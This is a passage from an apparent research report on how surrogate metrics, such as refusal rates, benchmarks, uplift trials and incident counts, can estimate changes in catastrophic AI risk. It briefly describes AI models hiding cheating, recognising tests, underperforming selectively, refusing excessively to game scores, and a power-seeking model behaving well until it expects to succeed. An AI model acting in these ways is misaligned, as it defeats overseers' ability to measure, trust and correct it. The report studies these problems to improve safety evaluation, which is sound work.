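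The 2008 paper also found a much better metric, the time until a patient's cancer returned or progressed, or the patient died. The paper measured effects with hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, so a ratio of 0.9 means the treatment cuts the rate by a tenth.

| | Early colorectal cancer | Advanced | Advanced, excluding one trial |
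|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Patients | 10,255 | 3,089 | 2,939 |
| Individual-level correlation | 0.96 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Trial-level correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The last row is a measure that Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed as an alternative to correlation. It is the smallest effect on the metric that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, researchers fit a line that predicts the effect on survival from the effect on the metric. In early colorectal cancer, the line was

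log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log(hazard ratio for recurrence or death).

They then draw limits on either side of the line, between which 95% of future trials' effects on survival should fall. The threshold is the point where those limits first exclude zero.

Suppose a new treatment improves the metric by a tenth (a hazard ratio of 0.90), the same relative change as in the running example. In early cancer, 0.90 is below the threshold of 0.93, and the line predicts an 8% fall in the death rate. In advanced cancer, the corresponding line predicts a 5% fall, but 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.86, so the true effect on survival could be zero. Both thresholds are calculated as if researchers knew the effect on the metric exactly. When they have only an estimate, its whole confidence interval has to be below the threshold.

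The results for advanced cancer depended heavily on one 150-patient trial that found very large benefits. Without that trial, the 95% interval for the trial-level correlation ran from 0.44 to just above 1. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues inferred that good validation requires treatments with a range of effects. Two earlier trials of interferon had shown almost no relation between effects on the metric and effects on survival, but interferon had no overall effect on either.

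The same metric performed less well for advanced stomach cancer. Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) describe an analysis of 20 trials with 4,069 patients, in which treatment effects on progression and survival were only moderately correlated and the researchers could not validate progression as a surrogate. So even within cancer medicine, trial-level association ranges from very strong to almost none, and it has to be measured again for each disease and type of treatment.

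Health agencies have adopted some of these lessons. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's health technology institute sets cut-offs for the correlation, and that under British guidance, association among patients is not enough on its own. They recommend more conditional approvals, in which patients can receive a drug based on surrogate results and later trials check the final outcome. No later trial will provide that check for a catastrophe.

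### Applying the conditions to catastrophic risk

The easiest condition to support is that the metric predicts the catastrophe. Few of the relevant catastrophes have happened, so the evidence has to come from forecasts, models of how a catastrophe might unfold, and smaller disasters. These sources may show whether the risk rises or falls with the metric, even when they give a poor estimate of how much.

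Prentice's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through the metric is harder to meet. Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows why the right event can be hard to choose. If "advanced cancer" excludes too many dangerous cases, screening may save lives without changing the metric. If it includes too many mild ones, screening may change how deadly the average counted case is. Defining "serious AI incident" poses the same problem. People can list other routes by which an intervention might affect a catastrophe but cannot show statistically that none remains.

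The proportion explained is impossible to estimate for a catastrophe because its formula divides by the intervention's effect on the catastrophe, which is unknown.

Principal stratification may work better for AI than for medicine, at least for the metric itself. Researchers can run copies of a model from the same starting point with and without an intervention, so they can nearly observe both S(0) and S(1). Random variation between runs would still obscure some changes, and researchers would see only what happens in the test, not whether a catastrophe follows.

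Researchers cannot estimate the trial-level association between a metric and the catastrophe, because there are no past interventions with known effects on both. They therefore cannot fit the line that predicts an intervention's effect on the catastrophe from its effect on the metric, or find a surrogate threshold.

Companies can check whether a metric predicts real harm by studying harms that are less severe than a catastrophe but frequent enough to count, such as account thefts or malware attacks that involve AI. They could introduce many safety measures in randomized trials and compare each one's effect in pre-release tests with its effect on the harm in actual use. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, detecting a 10% reduction takes about 15 million conversations per group, which a popular chatbot could supply.

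This would also check Kaur's requirements that test inputs represent those in real use and that good behaviour extends beyond the test prompts. But it would take many measures. If ten measures had a trial-level correlation of 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, even if the researchers knew each effect exactly. With 50 measures, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.88.

### Process measures in teams of AI agents

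A metric can explain much of the effect of safety measures on one task and little on another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of one AI manager and eight AI programmers to build software. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients it treated. In the other task, the program recommended news articles, and the safety score was the share of its top 50 articles that were not misinformation. Each task also had a business goal that conflicted with safety.

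The teams generally built less safe programs than a single agent did. Srinivasan and colleagues thought each agent in a team might leave safety to the others, so they recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it did harm, and tried to fix it. They estimated how much each change to the team raised the safety score, and how much of that gain remained after adjusting for these three behaviours. The calculation has the same form as the proportion explained.

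| Change from the ordinary team | Sepsis: gain in points | Share explained | News: gain in points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 | 16% |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 | 13% |
| One agent responsible for safety | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 | 111% |
| A written safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 | 23% |

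On the sepsis task, the behaviours explained most of the gain from using a single agent or appointing a safety lead. They explained almost none of the gain from the safety document, which seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Anyone who judged the document by whether agents tested the program and fixed problems would have dismissed it, even though it raised the safety score by 15 points.

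On the news task, the behaviours did not explain a statistically significant part of any gain. The 111% figure is unreliable because the gain was close to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues argue from the precision of their estimates that the true shares were small. Agents in the ordinary team discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

The share of the single-agent gain that the behaviours explained also varied by model. On the sepsis task, it was 56% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 118% with Opus 4.6. On the news task, it was 21% and −25%, respectively. The size of the safety gap on one task was also a poor guide to its size on another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams scored 59 points below a single agent on sepsis but only three points below on news.

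These shares describe associations, not causal effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the changes to the teams but only observed how the agents then behaved. On the sepsis task, discovering harm was associated with a safety score almost 18 points lower, after adjusting for testing and attempted fixes, probably because there was more harm to discover. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's final score, which could have strengthened the apparent link between the behaviours and safety, even though the model had to support every label with a quotation.

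We can estimate a rough trial-level association by treating each of the five changes as a separate trial. The explained part of a gain is the change's effect on the three behaviours, weighted by how strongly each behaviour predicts safety. Its correlation with the total gain is about 0.83 on the sepsis task and 0.45 on the news task. With only five changes, the 95% interval for the sepsis figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. Both correlations are probably too high, because the weights come from the same runs and every gain is measured against the same ordinary team.

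### From lesser harms to the catastrophe

Even if a metric reliably predicted effects on lesser harms, someone would have to argue that effects on the catastrophe follow the same pattern. The argument works best when the catastrophe has to pass through the lesser harm. Let L be the lesser harm, so that

P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L).

If L has a 20% chance and leads to the catastrophe 5% of the time, the risk is 1%. An intervention that lowers the chance of L to 18% without changing the 5% lowers the risk to 0.9%, as in the running example. For example, an attacker must make an engineered virus before releasing it, so success at the laboratory tasks in the trial of novices is closer to a necessary step than a model's answers to written questions are.

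Evidence about harms of different severity can strengthen the argument. If many interventions each reduced minor, moderate and severe incidents by similar proportions, it would be reasonable to expect some reduction in even worse ones. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, arguing that a relationship deserves more confidence if it stays the same across different patients and treatments.

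The main weakness is that P(C | L) may change. Safeguards usually stop the least capable attackers first, who are also the least likely to cause a catastrophe. If none of the incidents that an intervention prevented would have led to a catastrophe, the chance of L would still fall from 20% to 18%, but the chance that an incident led to a catastrophe would rise from 5% to 5.6%, and the overall risk would remain 1%.

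In the arrhythmia trial, lesser harms did not predict the deaths. New nonfatal heart attacks, fainting and heart failure were about as common among patients on the drugs as among those on placebo. A researcher who had counted only these events would have concluded that the drugs were harmless, even though all of them are much closer to death than a premature heartbeat is.

A relationship between a metric and an outcome that held for past interventions may also fail for new ones. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues warned that their results came from older chemotherapies and might not apply to newer drugs that work differently. AI systems change faster than cancer drugs, and a safeguard that stops today's models from helping criminals may not restrain a later model that acts on its own.

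Some dangers may produce no lesser harms. A model that intends to seize power has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed, so it could cause few or no minor incidents before then. For that kind of danger, a fall in lesser harms is little evidence that the risk has fallen. It is much better evidence that the risk from misuse has fallen, because attackers of varying skill have to go through the same steps and researchers can check whether a safeguard also stops the most skilled.

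Companies rely on a similar chain when they use early clicks to predict later sales. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, found that some violations of the surrogate conditions in online experiments are large enough to make the results misleading but too small for a standard check to detect, even when final sales are known for some customers.

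## Choosing among metrics: precision against validity

Researchers have to decide what to measure even when they cannot check a metric against the catastrophe itself. Refusal rates are easy to measure precisely but only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. Trials in which people attempt laboratory work with an AI system's help are more closely connected to that risk, but their results are much noisier. Researchers can use a simple model to weigh precision against validity.

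### How much a measurement explains

Take a large set of interventions. Each has a true effect α on the metric and a true effect β on the probability of the catastrophe. Researchers measure a = α + e, where e is random error unrelated to α and β. Let ρ be the correlation between α and β across interventions (the trial-level association), and let r be the share of the variation in measured effects that is real:

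r = Var(α) / [Var(α) + Var(e)].

Because the error is unrelated to β, the covariance of a and β is the same as that of α and β, which is ρ√[Var(α) Var(β)]. The squared correlation between the measured effect and β is therefore

Cov(a, β)² / [Var(a) Var(β)] = ρ² Var(α) / [Var(α) + Var(e)] = ρ²r.

A squared correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains. Such a prediction from the measured metric therefore explains a share ρ²r of the variation in interventions' effects on the risk.

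| Metric | ρ | r | Share explained | With four times the data | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, loosely linked | 0.2 | 0.98 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Noisy, closely linked | 0.6 | 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 36% |

The noisy metric explains more than four times as much as the precise one, and more data would improve it further. The precise metric has almost reached its ceiling of ρ². It would be the better choice only if r for the noisy metric fell below 0.11, where the standard deviation of the error would be nearly three times that of the real effects.

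Learning the value of the noisy metric reduces the standard deviation of our uncertainty about an intervention's effect by only 9%, and learning the value of the precise one reduces it by only 2%. If effects follow a normal distribution and interventions are as likely to do harm as good, the noisy metric has the right sign 64% of the time and the precise one 56%.

Researchers can estimate r by repeating a test, but for catastrophes ρ is a judgement, and the values of 0.2 and 0.6 are only illustrations. A rough judgement may still be enough to choose between metrics. In this example, the noisy metric is better as long as its ρ is above 0.28, so two people who put it at 0.4 and 0.8 can agree on what to measure. They also have to agree on its sign, because a metric with a ρ of −0.6 would explain just as much, but an improvement in it would suggest that risk had risen.

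Better test design can raise r cheaply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their method comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination d, and estimates the chance of a safe answer as

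P = 1 / (1 + exp[−d(θ − b)]).

A question provides information in proportion to d²P(1 − P), where d measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones and P is the model's probability of passing. The best questions for a model therefore have a high d and are ones it is about equally likely to pass or fail. Choosing each question based on the previous answers made it possible to estimate a model's score on several benchmarks with about ten questions, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar savings on some benchmarks.

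A ten-question test can distinguish models that differ substantially, but it cannot detect a fall in a harm rate from 1% to 0.9%. A short test also leaves ρ unchanged, however precisely it reproduces the full benchmark's score.

### How online companies choose metrics

Technology companies face the same trade-off whenever they test a change to a product. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the new version and the rest the old one. The outcome it cares about, often called the north star, may be whether people are still using the product months later. This outcome is slow to measure and hard to change, so companies look for a proxy.

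*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Metrics that showed statistically significant effects more often tended to track the long-term effect on the north star metric less closely. The short-term value of the north star metric correlated best with the long-term effect but showed significant effects least often.

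Their method searches for weighted averages of metrics that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other weighting improves either sensitivity or correlation without reducing the other. They tested one such proxy on more than 500 later experiments, where it gave significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy was never significant in the wrong direction in these experiments.

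*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson et al., 2023) combines precision and validity in a single number, proxy quality, which equals ρ√r. The paper estimates it from 307 A/B tests, most with between one million and 100 million users. One metric agreed well with significant long-term results but was significant in only 6% of tests, and it had a proxy quality of 0.17. Another agreed less well but was significant in 37% of tests, and it had a higher proxy quality of 0.26. Precision therefore sometimes matters more than validity. The best combination of metrics reached 0.30, so it explained only about 9% of the variation in long-term effects, even with such large samples.

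The best combination also depends on the size of the next experiment. The method gives more weight to sensitive metrics when the experiment is small and noise dominates, and to metrics that follow the outcome closely when it is large. It also avoids giving high weights to two metrics that carry the same information. If the measured effects of the two metrics in the table above were unrelated to each other, together they would explain 22% of the variation.

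Raw correlations between measured effects can greatly exaggerate ρ, because chance differences between two groups of users affect both the metric and the outcome. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of 0.53. An AI company that compared flagged conversations with account thefts among the same users would have to correct for this.

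Both methods require hundreds of past experiments that measured the metrics and the outcome, and both assume that future changes will resemble past ones. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and recommend checking it with a holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes that the company launched because of the proxy. When a company can measure the outcome at least roughly, it can combine that measurement with the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to do this, using past experiments to judge the proxy's quality.

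Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which uses records of individuals instead of a library of experiments. Analysts build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term metrics and personal characteristics, using data on people whose outcomes they know. They then predict the outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

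*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random, given people's characteristics. Prentice's condition must hold for the metrics and characteristics together. The metrics must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

Adding more metrics makes Prentice's condition more plausible, because together they capture more of the treatment's effect. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the condition can fail even when they capture all of it. An example from Chen shows why. Let T be 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and let U be a hidden trait. The metric is S = T + U and the outcome is Y = S + U. Treatment raises the outcome by 1, entirely through the metric. If half the people receive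 the treatment and U has a variance of 1, a straight-line prediction of Y from S has a slope of 1.8, because people with a high S also tend to have a high U. The index would then estimate an effect of 1.8 instead of 1.

Companies can discover such errors because they eventually observe the outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months, and the two were indistinguishable after the first month of data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to estimate effects at day 63. The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but it found only 65% to 79% of the changes that those results would have led the company to launch.

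The Netflix index was an autosurrogate, which predicts a long-run effect from the short-run effect on the same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Global catastrophes provide no short-run effect to multiply, because the number of catastrophes stays at zero until one happens.

### Errors large enough to mislead and too small to detect

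Chen compared seven ways of estimating a long-term effect when the outcome is known for only some customers. The comparison covered 11 kinds of simulated data, with up to 2,000 repetitions of each case. The simplest method ignores the metric and uses only customers with known outcomes. The surrogate index relies on predictions for everyone. A method called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference") uses the predictions but corrects them:

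estimate = effect among customers with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all customers − predicted effect among customers with known outcomes),

where λ is a weight that the method chooses to minimise the variance. If the customers with known outcomes are a random sample, any bias in the predictions cancels out, on average, inside the brackets.

When the whole effect went through the metric and a fifth of outcomes were known, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by about two-thirds compared with the simplest method, and PPI++ reduced it by less than a third. The surrogate index loses its advantage when part of the treatment's effect bypasses the metric. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true effect in simulations with 10,000 customers. The last column shows how often a standard test found that the surrogate index and PPI++ disagreed by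 more than chance would explain.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the metric | Surrogate index | PPI++ | Check raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 95.2% | 6% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% | 13% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% | 63% |

In the middle row, nearly a third of the surrogate index's intervals miss the true effect, and the check usually fails to detect a problem. Chen measured the range in which fewer than 90% of the intervals contain the true effect but the check has less than an even chance of detecting a problem. With 10,000 customers, this range runs from about 9% to 37% of the effect bypassing the metric. With 100,000, it runs from about 3% to 16%.

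More data therefore shifts the blind spot to smaller biases but does not remove it. The surrogate index's coverage falls below 90% once its bias reaches about two-thirds of its standard error. An alarm has an even chance of going off only when the bias is almost twice the standard error of the difference between the two methods, which is larger because PPI++ is noisier. Both standard errors shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. Chen located the ends of the blind spot in only one type of simulation, so it could be wider or narrower under other violations.

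Real data gave an even worse result. In the Hillstrom experiment, a retailer randomly sent marketing emails to two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The metric was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether the customer bought something. The emails raised the visit rate from 10.6% to 16.7%, but they also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%, an effect that the visit rate does not capture.

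In each of 500 random splits, Chen hid 80% of the outcomes and tried to recover the effect found in the full data. The surrogate index had a bias of 24.9%, and only 7.2% of its intervals contained the full-data effect. The check flagged a problem in 11% of the splits. PPI++ had a bias of 1.6%, and 97% of its intervals contained the effect, but it was only 3% more precise than an estimate that ignored website visits.

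PPI++ can also be unreliable when outcomes are rare. Chen drew samples of 30,000 people from an advertising experiment in which about 0.2% of the control group made a purchase. The average sample had fewer than two known purchases in that group, and only 85% of the PPI++ intervals contained the effect estimated from the full data.

There are no known outcomes for a catastrophe, so analysts can neither apply the PPI++ correction nor run the check. They have to rely on something like the surrogate index and trust its assumptions. PPI++ could be more useful for lesser harms. For example, a company could have an AI judge label every conversation and have people review a random sample, then use the reviews to correct the judge's estimate of a safeguard's effect.

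### Metrics that track capability

A safety metric may have a low ρ because it mostly measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this across dozens of models. It combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

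| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
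| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But the larger model would probably know more about biological weapons.

Suppose half the variation in a metric's true effects comes from safety-specific improvements and half from capability. If capability does not affect the risk, ρ² is at most 0.5. If capability raises the risk as much as the safety improvements lower it, ρ is zero, and even a perfect measurement of the metric would not help estimate the risk.

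A high correlation with capability suggests that a property will improve anyway as models do, even if it is important, so an intervention that improves it a little sooner may have little effect on risk. Testing the same model with and without the intervention removes much of the confounding, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to rules like this once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend benchmarks whose scoring already separates safety from capability. For example, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with their Brier scores, but 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

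A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), also found that scoring matters. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Models' scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with their average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with their accuracy on the safe records alone.

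The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 across only nine models. Similarly, R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, appeared to conflict across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but were unrelated across 18 (0.02). An estimate of ρ from a handful of models or interventions could be just as far off.

Different benchmarks also rank models differently. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and the worst accuracy on R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a small model may score well partly because it isn't capable of finishing the task. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to separate safety from capability, by instructing a model to adopt different personality traits and checking whether its safety score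 changes while its capability stays the same.

### Metrics that developers optimise for

A metric can also lose validity when people optimize for it. If a developer trains models to improve a score, or releases whichever version scores best, some of the improvement may come from changes that affect only the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

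R-Judge shows how easily a score can reward the wrong behaviour. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so this model would score 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues scored, although those five could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

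Refusal rates have a similar weakness, because a developer can raise them by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, which might do little to stop a determined attacker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models scoring higher on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

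The precision formula does not reveal this problem, and gaming can make a metric look more precise. Suppose developers start making changes that move the noisy metric (ρ = 0.6, r = 0.5) but not the risk. If these changes add variance equal to three times the original variance in true effects, r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because more of the measured variation is real. But ρ falls to 0.3, and the share explained drops from 18% to 7%.

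Statistical checks can catch some gaming. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on some test questions but not others, and looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of such cases, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that is more cautious on every question produces no odd pattern, so detecting it requires an earlier record of its behaviour. The models tested were following simple instructions, and a model that had learned to disguise its behaviour could be much harder to catch.

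Developers can protect a metric's validity by keeping it out of training and release decisions, for the same reason online companies keep a holdback. They can use one set of scenarios to improve a model and reserve another, written by different people, to check whether the improvement carries over. The reserved set becomes a little less independent each time they use it to choose between models.

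### Comparing metrics for AI safety

The table below rates five metrics by how well they would help to judge an intervention. The ratings are judgements and depend on the danger in question. Two of the precision ratings rest on rough calculations. A trial as large as the one with 153 novices has a minimum detectable effect of about 11 percentage points when success rates are about 6%. If there would be 100 incidents a year without an intervention and nothing else changes, comparing one year with another gives 80% power only to detect a fall of about 36% or more.

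| Metric | Precision | Closeness to the outcome | Responsiveness to interventions | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | **High.** Prompts are cheap, so testers can use thousands. | **Low.** An attacker can rephrase the request or use another model. | **High** for refusal training, but **none** for measures outside the model, such as identity checks. | **Low.** A model can refuse too much or recognise the test. |
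| Rates of cheating on tasks | **Medium.** Runs are cheap, but varied scenarios are expensive to write. | **Low to medium.** Cheating may indicate that a model would evade human control, but has little to do with misuse. | **High.** Training can change the rate quickly. | **Low.** Training may teach a model to hide its cheating. |
| Human uplift trials | **Low.** Participants are few and each trial takes weeks. | **Medium to high** for biological misuse, because an attacker has to complete similar steps. **Low** for other dangers. | **Medium.** A trial can compare models with and without a safeguard, but would miss a small effect. | **High.** Laboratory success is hard to fake, though a sponsor could choose unsuitable tasks or participants. |
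| Incident counts | **Low** for severe incidents and **higher** for minor ones, which are more common. | **Medium** if the catastrophe would develop from similar incidents. **Low** if it could come without warning. | **Medium.** Many kinds of measures can affect the count, but so can growth in AI use. | **Medium.** The harm is real, but companies can under-report it or narrow the definition. |
| Expert forecasts | **Low** for the level of risk. **Medium** for the believed effect, if each expert gives both probabilities. | **Uncertain.** The question is about the catastrophe itself, but nobody knows how accurate the answers are. | **Low to medium.** Experts have to know about the intervention, and rounding can hide its effect. | **Medium.** Developers cannot train a model to change the forecasts directly, but they can choose what experts see. |

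## From a measured effect to a change in risk

Researchers who have measured an intervention's effect on a metric still have to convert that effect into basis points of catastrophic risk. They usually use a chain model, which breaks the route to a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For a biological attack, the steps might be that someone wants to cause an epidemic, can make the pathogen, avoids arrest, and releases something that spreads.

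### How errors multiply

With five steps, the risk from one route is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose we know each one only to within a factor of 3, or 1.10 log units. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the error in the product is 1.10 × √5 = 2.46 log units, or a factor of about 12. A risk estimated at 1% could then be anywhere from 0.09% to 12%.

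The range is much wider if the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be if one very cautious person guessed every step, and the product could then be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Splitting the model into smaller steps helps only if those steps are easier to estimate. With ten independent steps, each known to within a factor of 3, the product is known only to within a factor of 32.

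### What cancels and what does not

A chain model can be much better at estimating relative effects than levels of risk. If an intervention halves p₃ and doesn't change the other four probabilities, it halves P. Those four probabilities, and any errors in them, cancel when we divide P with the intervention by P without it.

Halving the probability of one step halves the risk only if the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, which is another form of Prentice's requirement. If the intervention mostly stops the least capable attackers, those who remain are more likely to complete the later steps, and the risk falls by less than half.

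Most catastrophes can also happen in several ways, and people who cannot use one route may try another. The effect on the total risk is therefore

relative cut in total risk = s × c × (1 − d),

where s is the pathway's share of the risk, c is the cut in the step, and d is the share of the prevented risk that moves to other routes (displacement). The table starts from a total risk of 1%.

| Pathway's share | Cut in the step | Displaced | Cut in total risk | New total risk |
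|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | None | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | Half | 5% | 0.95% |
| 20% | 100% | None | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 50% | None | 2.5% | 0.975% |
| 20% | 50% | 120% | −2% | 1.02% |

The top row is the running example. The third row shows that even a perfect barrier cannot remove more than the pathway's share of the risk. In the last row, attackers switch to a more dangerous route, so the intervention raises the risk.

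The pathway's share of the total risk can be very uncertain. In the running example, the pathway contributes 0.2 percentage points and other routes contribute 0.8. If the figure for the other routes is right but the pathway's could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, its share could be from 2% to 75%. Halving the step would then cut the total risk by between 1% and 37%. The share is less uncertain when the same error affects every pathway. For example, overestimating how many people want to cause mass deaths would inflate the estimated risk from every kind of deliberate attack, and much of that error would cancel when calculating the share.

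Calculating the absolute effect requires the pathway's level of risk, but not its share of total risk. Halving a 0.2% risk removes 0.1 percentage points. If the 0.2% could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, the true effect could be from about 0.01 to 1.2 points.

### A model of AI and bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a chain model to estimate how the results of AI tests might translate into risk. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and that an individual or a group of up to five starts deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six factors:

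- the number of people with enough education and money to attempt an attack;
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as detection by the police;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that probability by the sixth gives the expected number of deaths. Righetti drew on case studies, comparisons with other fields, interviews, and the 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters on biological risk.

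The model compares the present with a future in which a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and a panel of experts judges that AI can help to write satisfactory attack plans. The forecasts assume no new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% intervals.

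| | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers: annual chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

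The top of Righetti's interval for the present risk is 70 times the bottom, but Righetti's central estimates imply that the AI advance multiplies the risk by about seven, and the reviewers' estimates imply about six. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the reviewers could see Righetti's analysis and may have anchored on it.

A single model uses the same guesses in both scenarios about, for example, how easily an epidemic takes off, so errors in those guesses cancel in the ratio of the two risks. If two teams had estimated the risks separately and their errors were unrelated, the 90% interval around the sevenfold increase would run from about 0.3 to 150, so AI might even have lowered the risk.

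The AI advance changes more than one step. Righetti assumes it would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try to make a virus. Multiplying the model's central values gives a rise from 0.17% to 1.4%, roughly eightfold. (The table's figures differ slightly because they come from simulations.) If the share who try stayed the same, the risk would rise only to 0.8%, less than fivefold. A laboratory trial could measure how much AI helps people make a virus, but not how many more people would try.

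A pathway's share of the risk can change as technology does. Under the same central values, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about 70% of the risk without the AI advance and 18% with it. A measure that halved the risk from this group would therefore cut the modelled total by 35% in the first case and 9% in the second.

Righetti's model leaves out states, larger terrorist groups, accidents and diseases that do not spread between people. It therefore cannot give the share of all biological risk that comes from lone attackers, which is needed to convert an effect on this pathway into an effect on total risk.

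### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have used chains of this kind for decades, with much better data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to study events that could have led to reactor core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen the reports that plants have to file about operational events. They then calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

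For example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply in July 2024. Its emergency generators started and the core was not damaged, but the NRC put the chance of core damage in that situation at 4 in a million. When equipment is broken or unavailable but no event like a power loss occurs, NRC staff calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

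An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. According to an earlier NRC report, the last significant precursor occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

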